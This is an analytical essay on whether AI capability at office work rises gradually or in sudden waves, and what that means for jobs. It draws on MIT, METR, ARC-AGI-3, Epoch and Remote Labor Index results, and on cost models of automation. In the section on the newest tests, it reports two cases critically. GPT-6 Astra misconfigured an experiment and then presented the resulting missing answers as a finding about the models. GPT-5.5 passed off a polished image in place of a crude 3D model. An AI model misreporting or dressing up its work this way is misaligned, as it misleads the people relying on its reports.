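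MIT's existing ratings allow a partial test. For each scenario, one could rank the five models that answered it from weakest to strongest. If tasks flip cleanly from failure to success, and in the same order for every model, a stronger model should never fail where a weaker one succeeded. Only six of the 32 possible sequences of five verdicts meet this condition, so one could count how often the actual sequences do. Grading errors would blur the result, though. If 13% of verdicts are wrong, as METR's experience with outside contractors suggests, about half of the scenarios contain at least one wrong verdict.

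Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, so it is unlikely that a wave raised performance across one whole family while the others did not improve. But each family is so broad that AI could have gone from failing to succeeding on contract summaries, or on every task in a family that depends on arithmetic, without making the family's average look unusual.

In METR's repeated runs, a GPT-5 agent had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks, which allows a rough estimate of how quickly a single task changes. If tasks enter this mixed stage at a steady pace, the share of tasks in it equals the yearly rise in the average multiplied by the number of years each task spends there. MIT's average rises by eight to ten points a year. If a third of office tasks were also in the mixed stage, each would spend three to four years there, compared with almost 11 years for the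 group average to climb from 10% to 90%. Single tasks would then change about three times as fast as the average suggests, but still gradually.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have already had a similar argument about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an ability as emergent if models perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. Deep Ganguli and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that abilities can appear abruptly and are hard to predict from smaller models.

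Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring might be creating the jumps. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer matches the correct one. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the pieces of text a model produces one at a time, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right.

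| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The share of correct tokens rises steadily down the table, but the share of perfect answers stays near zero until the model gets about 80% of tokens right, then rises sharply.

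The arithmetic is the same as in the compounding argument for crashing waves, with tokens in place of steps. Whether the jump is a "mirage" depends on how the answer will be used. A restaurant can't use a bill with nine correct digits out of ten, so for it the jump is real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what a metric means for mastery of the task. The finer score is still useful as a warning, because it rises before the first perfect answer appears.

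MIT's pass mark of 7 out of 9 also makes the scoring all-or-nothing. Suppose one model's answers to a task average 6 points and the next model's average 7, both with a standard deviation of half a point. The share of usable answers then rises from about 16% to 84%. Across all of MIT's ratings the standard deviation is 1.94 points, and with that much variation the same one-point improvement raises the share only from about 40% to 60%. Pooling many tasks can therefore make an abrupt change look gradual. The raw scores could show whether workers get a warning, because answers to a task should score 5 or 6 for a while before they pass.

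Scoring doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models at intermediate points in training. Performance on multiple-choice exams began to rise sharply once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The same happened when they measured the probability the model gave the correct choice, a measure that can rise smoothly.

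Later experiments looked at single training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random starting points. When the models were tested on problems of other lengths, their scores fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure, so an average across clusters can be a score that no model has. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found sharp rises on a continuous measure, both during training and across model sizes. Its researchers could bring out an ability before it arose naturally by altering a few attention heads, the components that let a model relate one part of a text to another. They also cite a method for detecting "hidden breakthroughs" beneath smooth loss curves. These curves average over a huge number of predictions, much as MIT's success rate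 averages over thousands of tasks.

So a smooth total can hide sudden learning. But none of these experiments tested paid work, and learning to add is much simpler than planning a hotel's weekend roster.

### Eight months on ARC-AGI-3

The steepest recent rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In March, four frontier models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the test. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported 7.8% for that model's largest version. In August, Four Signals relayed a headline that put Claude Opus 5 at 30%. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude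 Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The scores for Astra and Fable come from the foundation's standard setup.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the games, and their length had little to do with its low score. People can solve most of them in a few minutes, and the model had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks.

If we treat the scores as success rates, the log-odds rose by about 6.6 in eight months, or about ten a year, compared with 0.41 a year for frontier models in the MIT study. But the scoring exaggerates the speed. For each level that an AI completes, the foundation divides the number of actions a fairly typical human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The foundation stops the attempt once the AI has used more than about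 five times as many actions as the human. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. So if an AI steadily became more efficient and got further into each game, its score would accelerate.

This can't explain the whole surge. An AI that completed every level just inside the cutoff would score about 4%, so a model scoring 0.5% had completed at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted as in the score. GPT-6 Astra must have completed at least 63% by the same weighting, because no game's score can exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Even if the older models completed as many levels as their scores allow, the log-odds of completion rose at a rate of more than five a year between March and September, over ten times MIT's pace.

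Some of the jumps came from the software around the model. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 solved all six levels after OpenAI turned on two similar settings. When the foundation tried specially built software with Claude Opus 4.6, the model's score rose from zero to 97.1% on one game but stayed at zero on another. Averaging the two results would have shown a moderate improvement, even though neither game had one.

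### A wave or a feature of new benchmarks?

The history of the ARC-AGI series favors the wave model. François Chollet, who devised the tests, wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) that models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on the first version, before OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's competition on the second version rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change". The paper that introduced ARC-AGI-3 also gives a reason to expect waves in paid work. Like the explanation of the gains in coding and mathematics, it links progress to exact feedback on answers. It adds that companies must pay to set up this feedback in each new field, so they will automate the most profitable fields first.

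However, the foundation selects puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard, and makes a new set when AI catches up, so scores on each set have to start near zero. In the ten-task example, a designer in year 4 might pick only the two tasks that will flip from failure to success in years 5 and 6. The score on this benchmark would go from zero to 100% in two years, while the average for all ten tasks rose from 40% to 60%. Developers also compete on famous benchmarks, and the foundation thinks that puzzles like those in its first two versions got into models' training. It designed the third version's private games to differ from the public ones, but acknowledges that all of them have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

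Selecting tasks that AI fails explains why surges are so common on benchmarks, but it can't create a surge out of slow progress. If AI improved by only ten points a year on every task, no choice of tasks would produce a score that went from under 1% to 79% in eight months. AI must go from failing to succeeding quickly on at least some tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 shows that this can happen across a whole family of tasks at nearly the same time. Crashing waves therefore exist, but a benchmark made of tasks that AI fails can't show how common they are in paid work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, so near-mastery of the ARC-AGI-3 games had not brought a similar leap in Epoch's work.

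### Data that would decide it

Researchers could settle this question by choosing tasks without regard to how well AI does them and giving the same tasks to every new model. With 300 tasks from O*NET, 20 successive frontier models and ten attempts per task, they would need 60,000 ratings, about as many as MIT collected. MIT used its ratings to cover a broad range of tasks, which was the right choice for measuring the effect of task length across the economy.

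Ten attempts at a task are too few to tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one, but enough to tell 10% from 90%. If the rising tide also holds for single tasks, most tasks would have mixed results for years, and their success rates would rise gradually together. If the averages hide waves, most tasks would have success rates near 0% or 100%, and would jump from the low rate to the high one within a model generation or two. Having several workers rate the same answers would help show whether low scores come from strict graders or hard tasks, and keeping the scores from 1 to 9 would show whether models come close to succeeding at a task before they succeed.

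The researchers would also need to check which tasks flip together. If the tasks in a job flip at different times, the worker sees a series of small changes, but if AI fails at all of them because of the same difficulty, most of the job could change at once. To find shared difficulties, researchers need records of how each attempt failed. The ARC Prize Foundation already keeps such records for its games. Its staff reviewed the recorded moves and reasoning from every public run of two models, game by game, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

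## How fast capability is rising and where the forecasts lead

A flat success-duration curve means that AI improves on short and long tasks together, but the improvement could take a few years or a whole career. To measure its speed, Mertens and colleagues added release dates to their equation and fitted it to 31,596 ratings of frontier models:

log-odds = 0.438 − 0.308 · log₁₀ T + 0.411 · R

T is the task duration in minutes, and R is the number of years from January 1, 2023 to the model's release. A model released in mid-May 2024 has an R of 1.37. On a 90-minute task, its log-odds of success are 0.438 − 0.602 + 0.563 = 0.40, which is a success rate of 60%. A model released in August 2025 has a success rate of 71% on the same task.

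The table gives the equation's results for four task lengths. The last two columns are extrapolations because the newest model in the data came out in August 2025.

| Task duration | May 2024 | August 2025 | December 2026 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69% | 79% | 86% | 96% |
| 90 minutes | 60% | 71% | 81% | 94% |
| 2.75 hours (the median task) | 58% | 70% | 80% | 93% |
| 24 hours | 51% | 63% | 75% | 91% |

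Between the first two dates, success rose by 7.9 points a year on five-minute tasks and by 10 points a year on 24-hour tasks. The gain in log-odds is the same 0.411 for every task, but it adds more percentage points when the success rate is near 50%.

Mertens and colleagues also report that the failure rate takes 2.2 years to halve for five-minute tasks and 2.8 years for 24-hour tasks. They calculate these times at the middle of their sample by comparing December 2024 with December 2025. In their equation, the failure rate on 24-hour tasks falls from 43% to 34% between those dates.

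These halving times get shorter as AI improves. In this model, the failure rate halves in about 0.69 / (δ · p) years, where δ is the yearly gain in log-odds and p is the current success rate. The halving time approaches 1.7 years as success becomes nearly certain. It is longer at stricter quality standards, where success rates are lower, even if the log-odds rise just as fast.

### Why the doubling time misleads

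The doubling time of 2.7 months sounds like a different world from ten points a year. In months, it depends on the slope β as well as on the yearly gain δ:

doubling time = 12 · log₁₀ 2 · |β| / δ

If the slope were −1.08, as in METR's pooled data, MIT's yearly gain would give a doubling time of 9.5 months. If the slope were about −2, as it is for METR's individual models, the doubling time would be almost 18 months. With either of these slopes or MIT's own, AI's success rate on a task near 50% would rise equally fast.

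The measured pace of automation hardly changed between the April and July versions of the MIT paper, although the fall in the doubling time from 3.8 months to 2.7 looks like a big acceleration. The April version had already estimated a yearly gain of 8 to 11 percentage points.

Time horizons are just as treacherous on a flat curve. For a frontier model released in December 2026, the equation implies these:

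- a 50% horizon of about 75,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work
- an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours
- a 90% horizon of 20 seconds

The 36-year figure isn't credible, because no task in the study is anywhere near that long. Taken alone, it would lead a manager to greatly overestimate what AI can do, while the last figure would lead them to greatly underestimate it. The underlying claim, shown in the table, is that AI gives a usable answer to about four in five typical tasks.

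### The forecasts for 2029 and 2030

In April, Mertens and colleagues projected that AI would succeed on most text-based tasks 80–95% of the time by 2029. In July, they projected 88–97% by 2030. Much of the increase comes from the later date. The April version projected a success rate close to 90% in 2029 for tasks that take a few hours, and the July equation gives 90% for the median task at the start of that year.

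Both forecasts use the most lenient standard, which counts an answer as a success if it is just usable without edits. Across all 41 models, requiring the quality of an average worker lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.42, and requiring better-than-average work lowers them by 1.40. Since the log-odds rise by 0.411 a year, these gaps are equal to about one year and three and a half years of progress. If the same gaps applied to frontier models, the success rate on the median task in January 2030 would be 93% for usable work, 90% for average work and 77% for better-than-average work.

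The last figure may be a little low, since models seem to be improving faster at producing superior answers than at meeting lower standards. In the July data, the log-odds of success on a 150-minute task were about 0.37 higher for models from 2025 than for older ones at the lowest standard, and 0.44 higher at the highest.

At every standard, progress in percentage points slows down near the top. The yearly gain is roughly δ · p · (1 − p), which is ten points at a success rate of 50%, under four at 90% and less than half a point at 99%. For the median task, the equation gives these dates:

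| Success rate | Failures | Release date of the first such model |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 5 | December 2026 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | December 2028 |
| 95% | 1 in 20 | October 2030 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | October 2034 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | May 2040 |

When success rates are already high, each tenfold reduction in failures takes five to six years. At the 96% success rate forecast for January 2030, a restaurant that used AI for a hundred jobs like the three handwritten checks would still get about four unusable answers. If someone has to read all hundred answers to find those four, the restaurant saves less than 96% of the labor.

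### How far to trust the trend line

The forecasts extend six quarters of data by more than four years. Sampling error is a minor problem because the standard error of the yearly gain is only 0.020, which changes the 2030 figure for the median task by about one point in either direction. A change in pace since August 2025 would matter much more. The next table shows the median task under four assumptions.

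| Yearly gain after August 2025 | December 2026 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 70% | 70% |
| Half the measured pace | 75% | 85% |
| The measured pace | 80% | 93% |
| Twice the measured pace | 87% | 99% |

MIT could already find out which row is closest by rerunning the survey with a few current frontier models. With the same number of ratings per model, the survey would distinguish 75% from 80%, and easily 80% from 87%.

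Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound, but the 2023–2025 trend could speed up, for example if developers find a way to train models on office work as effectively as they have on code. Still, there are good reasons to expect a slowdown eventually. Developers have already increased computing power by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may become too expensive. Algorithms may be improving more slowly, and chips are approaching physical limits.

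The projection also assumes that the log-odds of success rise in a straight line over time. To test this, Mertens and colleagues repeated the projection with a complementary log-log curve, which comes from the Weibull model of failures during a task, and got similar results. This supports the assumption less than it appears to, because as success rates approach 100%, both curves make the failure rate shrink by a constant percentage each year, so neither allows for failures that never go away.

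Some failures probably won't disappear as AI improves, because graders make mistakes and some scenarios may be too vague for any answer to satisfy everyone. If graders gave the wrong verdict on 13% of answers, as METR's experience with outside contractors suggests they might, a flawless AI would score 87%, which is below the bottom of the forecast for 2030. The measured success rate could therefore level off in the high eighties while the real one kept rising. Since MIT collected no human answers for comparison, nobody would know that AI had reached the limit of the test.

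### A forecast of a plateau

METR's horizons are the other main basis for forecasts. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute that these horizons are growing exponentially. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, to the horizons of the 15 best models METR had tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had said that such a curve would not start to slow until far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found that it had already started to slow on June 6, 2025.

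Ge and colleagues' curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison favors their curve. They measured errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted its line to minimize errors in the horizon's logarithm. By their measure, missing a 150-minute horizon by 15 minutes counts as far worse than estimating one minute for GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own.

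Later models have exceeded the ceiling predicted by the simple version of the curve. An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height at the turning point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before the turning point, had a horizon of just under two hours, so the curve should level off at around four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and even the lower end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours.

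Ge and colleagues also propose a more interesting model, in which two technologies multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from its size, data and ordinary training. "Reasoning" is the extra ability it gets from being trained to think through a problem before answering, and is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026.

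The general argument doesn't depend on those dates. Suppose progress comes from several technologies whose effects multiply, each growing exponentially at first and then leveling off. The total growth rate is the sum of their individual rates, so it drops whenever one levels off, and progress stops once they all have. A graph of the total can still look exponential for years, as long as a new technology takes over from each old one. Extending the graph means assuming there will be further breakthroughs as large as reasoning.

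This fairly describes the assumption behind METR's trend, and it applies to MIT's trend as well. If models' time horizons stop growing, their success rates on every task stop rising too. MIT's data are poorly suited to detecting such a plateau because they cover only the first year or so of reasoning models.

The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar predictions until about July 3, 2026, and then diverge. METR's November update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which points away from a plateau. But there is little data to settle the question. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian noted in October that its plot had no points after Claude Mythos in May. The two-part model also allows for a third technology, so continued growth would show that another breakthrough had arrived, without refuting the idea that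 growth depends on breakthroughs.

### Forecasts of much faster change

Two well-known forecasts predict much faster progress than MIT's. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI surpasses human programmers in early 2027 and then speeds up AI research so much that superhuman systems follow within the year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that AI might outperform Nobel laureates in most fields, and carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, as early as 2026, though he added that it could take much longer. In 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Job losses would also depend on how quickly employers adopt AI.

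On MIT's trend, AI would succeed on about 83% of median-length tasks in mid-2027. To reach 99% by the end of that year, frontier models would have to gain about 1.6 in log-odds a year from August 2025, nearly four times the measured pace. In METR's data, models have improved on software tasks at roughly the required rate since 2023. Near-complete automation of written office tasks by 2028 would therefore require AI to start improving at office work at the pace already seen in software.

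MIT's result is weak evidence against *AI 2027*. The scenario needs AI to be very good at one kind of work, AI research, and everything else follows from the faster research. An average over the work of waiters, lawyers and hotel managers could rise by ten points a year until AI got that good at research. MIT's equation also assumes a constant yearly gain, which rules out the feedback that drives the scenario. The disagreement is about whether AI can do AI research well enough to speed up its own progress, and whether that progress would spread to other work.

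### What the newest tests show

The MIT trend implies that a frontier model released in late 2026 will have a success rate of about 80% on a 2.75-hour task. No other test measures the same thing, so none can confirm or refute this figure, but several indicate what it leaves out.

According to Ge and colleagues, experts from each industry design GDPval's tasks, and other experts judge whether they prefer the AI's work to a professional's. MIT's graders had no human work to compare the AI's answers with, so the two percentages measure different things. Leaving ties aside, a model exactly as good as the professionals would win about half of GDPval's comparisons, but it might well score above 80% in the MIT survey, because many of its answers would be good enough without being better than a professional's.

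*APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to build tasks for AI, includes a test of multi-hour assignments in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Unlike MIT's models, the agents have to work across real office applications. The leading model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. This is near MIT's 80%, which suggests that using documents and spreadsheets need not be a huge obstacle. But the test covers three highly paid professions, and the match could easily be a coincidence.

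Epoch AI ran a round of testing in October, before the November test in which Hong found no model up to the standard of an Epoch employee. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

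The 65% is the share of requirements met, so it isn't directly comparable to MIT's slightly higher success rate. Epoch would hand a task to a model only if the model met every requirement. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about once in 74 attempts. Real requirements aren't independent, but a model can still score 65% without completing a single task. Much of this work would score 4 to 6 on MIT's scale, which means it is useful with edits.

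Epoch's tasks also require the model to gather context and use tools. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A grader in MIT's survey would have seen only a written plan for the experiment, which could have looked good.

The collection of tasks also changes as AI improves. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing mastered tasks keeps the average score down, so the average will understate progress. The staff can now mostly delegate a task that AI once failed, which feels to them more like a small wave than a rise of ten points a year.

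The Remote Labor Index is the hardest of the four tests. It has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product, and human evaluators decide whether it is at least as good as the paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 meets that standard on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent met it on 2.5%.

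The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, according to a Chinese technology press report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). MIT's equation predicts that a mid-2026 model succeeds 73% of the time on a written task of that length. Requiring the quality of an average worker would lower this to about 64%, so the stricter standard explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap must come from the work itself, since these projects require a model to make a floor plan or a training video, which models in MIT's survey only describe.

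Human judges matter a great deal on this test. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the score human judges gave it, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. The center says OpenAI found a similar but smaller problem with GDPval's automated grader, which agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

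In the index, success also stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer, which bears directly on waves and tides. The center concluded that time horizons make no sense for this work. For example, AI still can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but it can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

This independently supports MIT's flat curve, using a test without MIT's main weaknesses. The professionals who did the work supplied the durations, and no 700-word limit reduced long projects to the size of short ones. With Fable 5's roughly 38 successes, a fitted slope would have a margin of error of about 0.6, so a flat line is hard to reconcile with METR's −1.08, let alone −2. Success may still fall steeply with length within single fields, as it does in coding, and the mixture of fields may hide this.

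The best score also rose quickly, gaining 13 percentage points in under eight months, about twice MIT's yearly pace. Points are harder to gain near zero, and in log-odds, which account for this, the score rose by 2.0, or about three a year, compared with MIT's 0.411. Better tools contributed to the rise. The newest agents could operate professional software through a screen, and a second agent criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others. Employers can buy these improvements along with the model, so they count toward automation even if they don't reflect a better model.

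If the log-odds kept rising by three a year, a typical project would go from 10% to 90% success in about a year and a half. Three new scores are far too few to support that forecast, but they show that progress can follow the rising-tide pattern, in which success is unrelated to project length, and still be several times faster than the trend Mertens and colleagues describe as an upper bound.

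## Whether gradual capability means gradual job loss

Mertens and colleagues conclude that a rising tide gives workers, firms and governments several years to prepare, because AI is unlikely to go from doing a group of tasks badly to outperforming workers at them within a single year. But AI is improving at such a wide range of text-based work that people may struggle to protect themselves by moving to the text-based tasks it still does poorly. Mertens and colleagues therefore want policies that prepare for change across many occupations.

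Press accounts mostly repeated the reassuring interpretation. In April, Axios reported in *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* that, according to the research, AI would change how people work but not replace them en masse. Krass called the pattern "ultimately good news". The study can't support the Axios claim because it contains no data on employment, and nobody asked employers whether AI's answers would change how many people they hired.

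In the July revision, Mertens and colleagues write that their findings point to "the possibility of substantial labor market disruption in the near future", even though they measured slower progress than *AI 2027* assumes. They stress that they measured what AI can do, not how much employers use it, and leave the effects on jobs to future research.

How AI's success rates affect jobs depends on employers, who decide which work to give to AI and then how many people they still need and at what pay. Either decision can make jobs change suddenly even if AI improves gradually, or slowly even if AI improves quickly.

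### How steady progress can cause a sudden switch

In their November article, Thompson and Saccocio argue that firms will hand work to AI only once it becomes cheaper than a person, however good the demo. The cost of using AI includes reviewing its answers and correcting the bad ones. They add that going from usually right to reliably right is often the most expensive step.

An invented example shows what this can do to a worker. Suppose an employee does a task in $100 of paid time. An AI answer costs $10. Checking it costs another $60 of the employee's time, because a proper check means going back to the source material. If the answer is bad, the employee notices and does the whole task for $100. If nobody checks, each bad answer costs the firm $500: $100 to redo the work and $400 in compensation to a customer. With a success rate of p, the average cost per task is

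with checking: 10 + 60 + 100 · (1 − p)

without checking: 10 + 500 · (1 − p)

| AI's success rate | Employee alone | AI, every answer checked | AI, nothing checked | Paid employee time under the cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $100 | $110 | $210 | $100 |
| 75% | $100 | $95 | $135 | $85 |
| 80% | $100 | $90 | $110 | $80 |
| 84% | $100 | $86 | $90 | $76 |
| 86% | $100 | $84 | $80 | $14 |
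| 90% | $100 | $80 | $60 | $10 |

Below 70%, the firm has no reason to use AI for this task. Between 70% and 85%, it uses AI and checks everything, which saves some money but leaves the employee with most of the hours. Above 85%, checking costs more than the mistakes it prevents, so the firm stops checking. Its spending on the employee's time then falls from $76 to $14 per task, although AI has improved by only two percentage points.

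On MIT's trend, frontier models' success rate on a task of median length reached 70% in August 2025 and would rise from 84% to 86% between August 2027 and January 2028. The employee would spend about two years checking a slowly improving tool, and then lose nearly all of the work within a few months, with no unusual change in the success rate.

How abruptly a whole occupation loses work depends on how much firms differ. If a bad answer costs $1,000 instead of $500, the firm should keep checking until AI succeeds 93% of the time, which on the same trend happens in January 2030. If it costs $5,000, the threshold is almost 99%, which AI reaches in 2034. With such a mixture of firms, the occupation would lose work gradually, even though each employer switched abruptly. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the economist Berger (2026) similarly expects the overall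 change to take years and probably decades, as "a very long sequence of irregularly staggered occasionally-rapid transitions".

But firms with similar costs would switch at about the same time, especially since many buy from the same few AI developers and get each new model on the same day. Some will also misjudge the threshold. Axios mentions the payments company Klarna, which pulled back from AI-led customer service.

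### Why fast progress can reach jobs slowly

Thompson's interest in cost goes back to work on computer vision, AI that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which vision tasks firms could automate for less than they pay people. Three of the researchers, Martin Fleming, Wensu Li and Thompson, summarized the answer in *The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings. The "last mile" is the work of adapting a general AI model to a particular workplace.

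The group identified 414 tasks in O*NET that computer vision could replace in some way. It surveyed people who do them to find out how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building one, and compared that cost with the workers' pay. AI could technically do 80% of the tasks, but the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay.

Most of the gap comes from fixed costs. In one example, a small bakery has five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their work checking the quality of ingredients. Automating the checks would save at most $14,400 a year, far less than the system would cost. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more workers. But few employers are big enough for this to help much. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

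Cheaper technology lowers this barrier slowly, because costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly. Thompson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that, even if costs fell by 20% a year, it would take decades for automating vision tasks to make economic sense for firms. But a change in how suppliers sell AI could lower the barrier much faster. If they built systems for whole industries and charged competitive prices, AI would be cheaper than people for tasks that account for up to 88% of the pay for vision work. A small bakery that could never justify building a system could subscribe to one. Fixed costs can therefore delay automation for years and then stop being an obstacle for thousands of firms at once.

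Language models already look rather like that kind of shared service. Thompson and Saccocio acknowledge that a general-purpose model is far cheaper to start using than a custom vision system, so the 23% figure is probably too low for text-based work. Firms still have to connect the model to their records and find out where they can trust it. Suppose this costs $50,000 in the example above. At 80% success, the firm saves $10 per task and needs 5,000 tasks to recover the cost. At 90%, it saves $40 per task and needs 1,250. A firm with 100 such tasks a week recovers the cost in about a year at 80% success and three months at 90%. A firm with five a week needs about 19 years at 80% and almost five years at 90%.

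Regulation can also slow adoption, as Mertens and colleagues point out, and so can the way jobs combine tasks. *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said ten years ago that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by US regulators, but there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide what is urgent, explain the results and sign the reports. An aging population has also increased demand for scans. Radiology is a famous example because the prediction failed, so it is weak evidence about other jobs, but it shows that a decade of technical progress in a job's central task need not shrink the profession.

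Suppose text-based tasks take up 40% of the hours in an occupation, and AI takes over nine tenths of that work. People still have to do the rest of the job, so this frees only 36% of the hours, and 64 people can do what 100 did before. If customers buy no more than before, 36 jobs are lost, but employers still need all 100 people if the service becomes cheaper and customers buy 56% more of it.

Firms can also automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) extends the vision research to this case by estimating how complex each task is. For example, sorting animals by species is one task with 500 possible answers, while another job may need 20 separate yes-or-no judgments. Krass reports that the researchers found vision automation attractive for less than 4% of all US pay. He quotes Fleming, a co-author, as saying that full automation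 suits relatively few tasks and that partial automation is "pervasive". The complexity estimates started as guesses by a language model, so the exact share is uncertain.

### Why losing a task can raise pay

When AI takes over part of a job, the people who keep the job may earn more or less than before. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that this depends on whether AI automates the hard or the easy part of the job.

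Their theory assumes that people can do every task at or below their level of expertise but none above it, and that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify for what remains, so employment in the occupation rises and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people can do it well, so employment falls and pay rises.

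Computers automated routine tasks for both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. The inventory clerks lost some of their more skilled work, such as flagging certain pricing problems, and kept the counting and stocking. Their fortunes then went in opposite directions:

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
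|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Adjusted for inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while almost a third of their jobs disappeared, and inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their number nearly tripled.

Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 occupations, since two prove little. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialized the words in its description were, and compared task lists from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. In occupations that came to require more expertise, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, as the theory predicts. The number of tasks mattered separately from expertise, and occupations that lost more tasks than they gained tended to shrink. Autor and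 Thompson concede that accounting jobs might instead have declined because bookkeeping became more productive and customers needed only so much of it.

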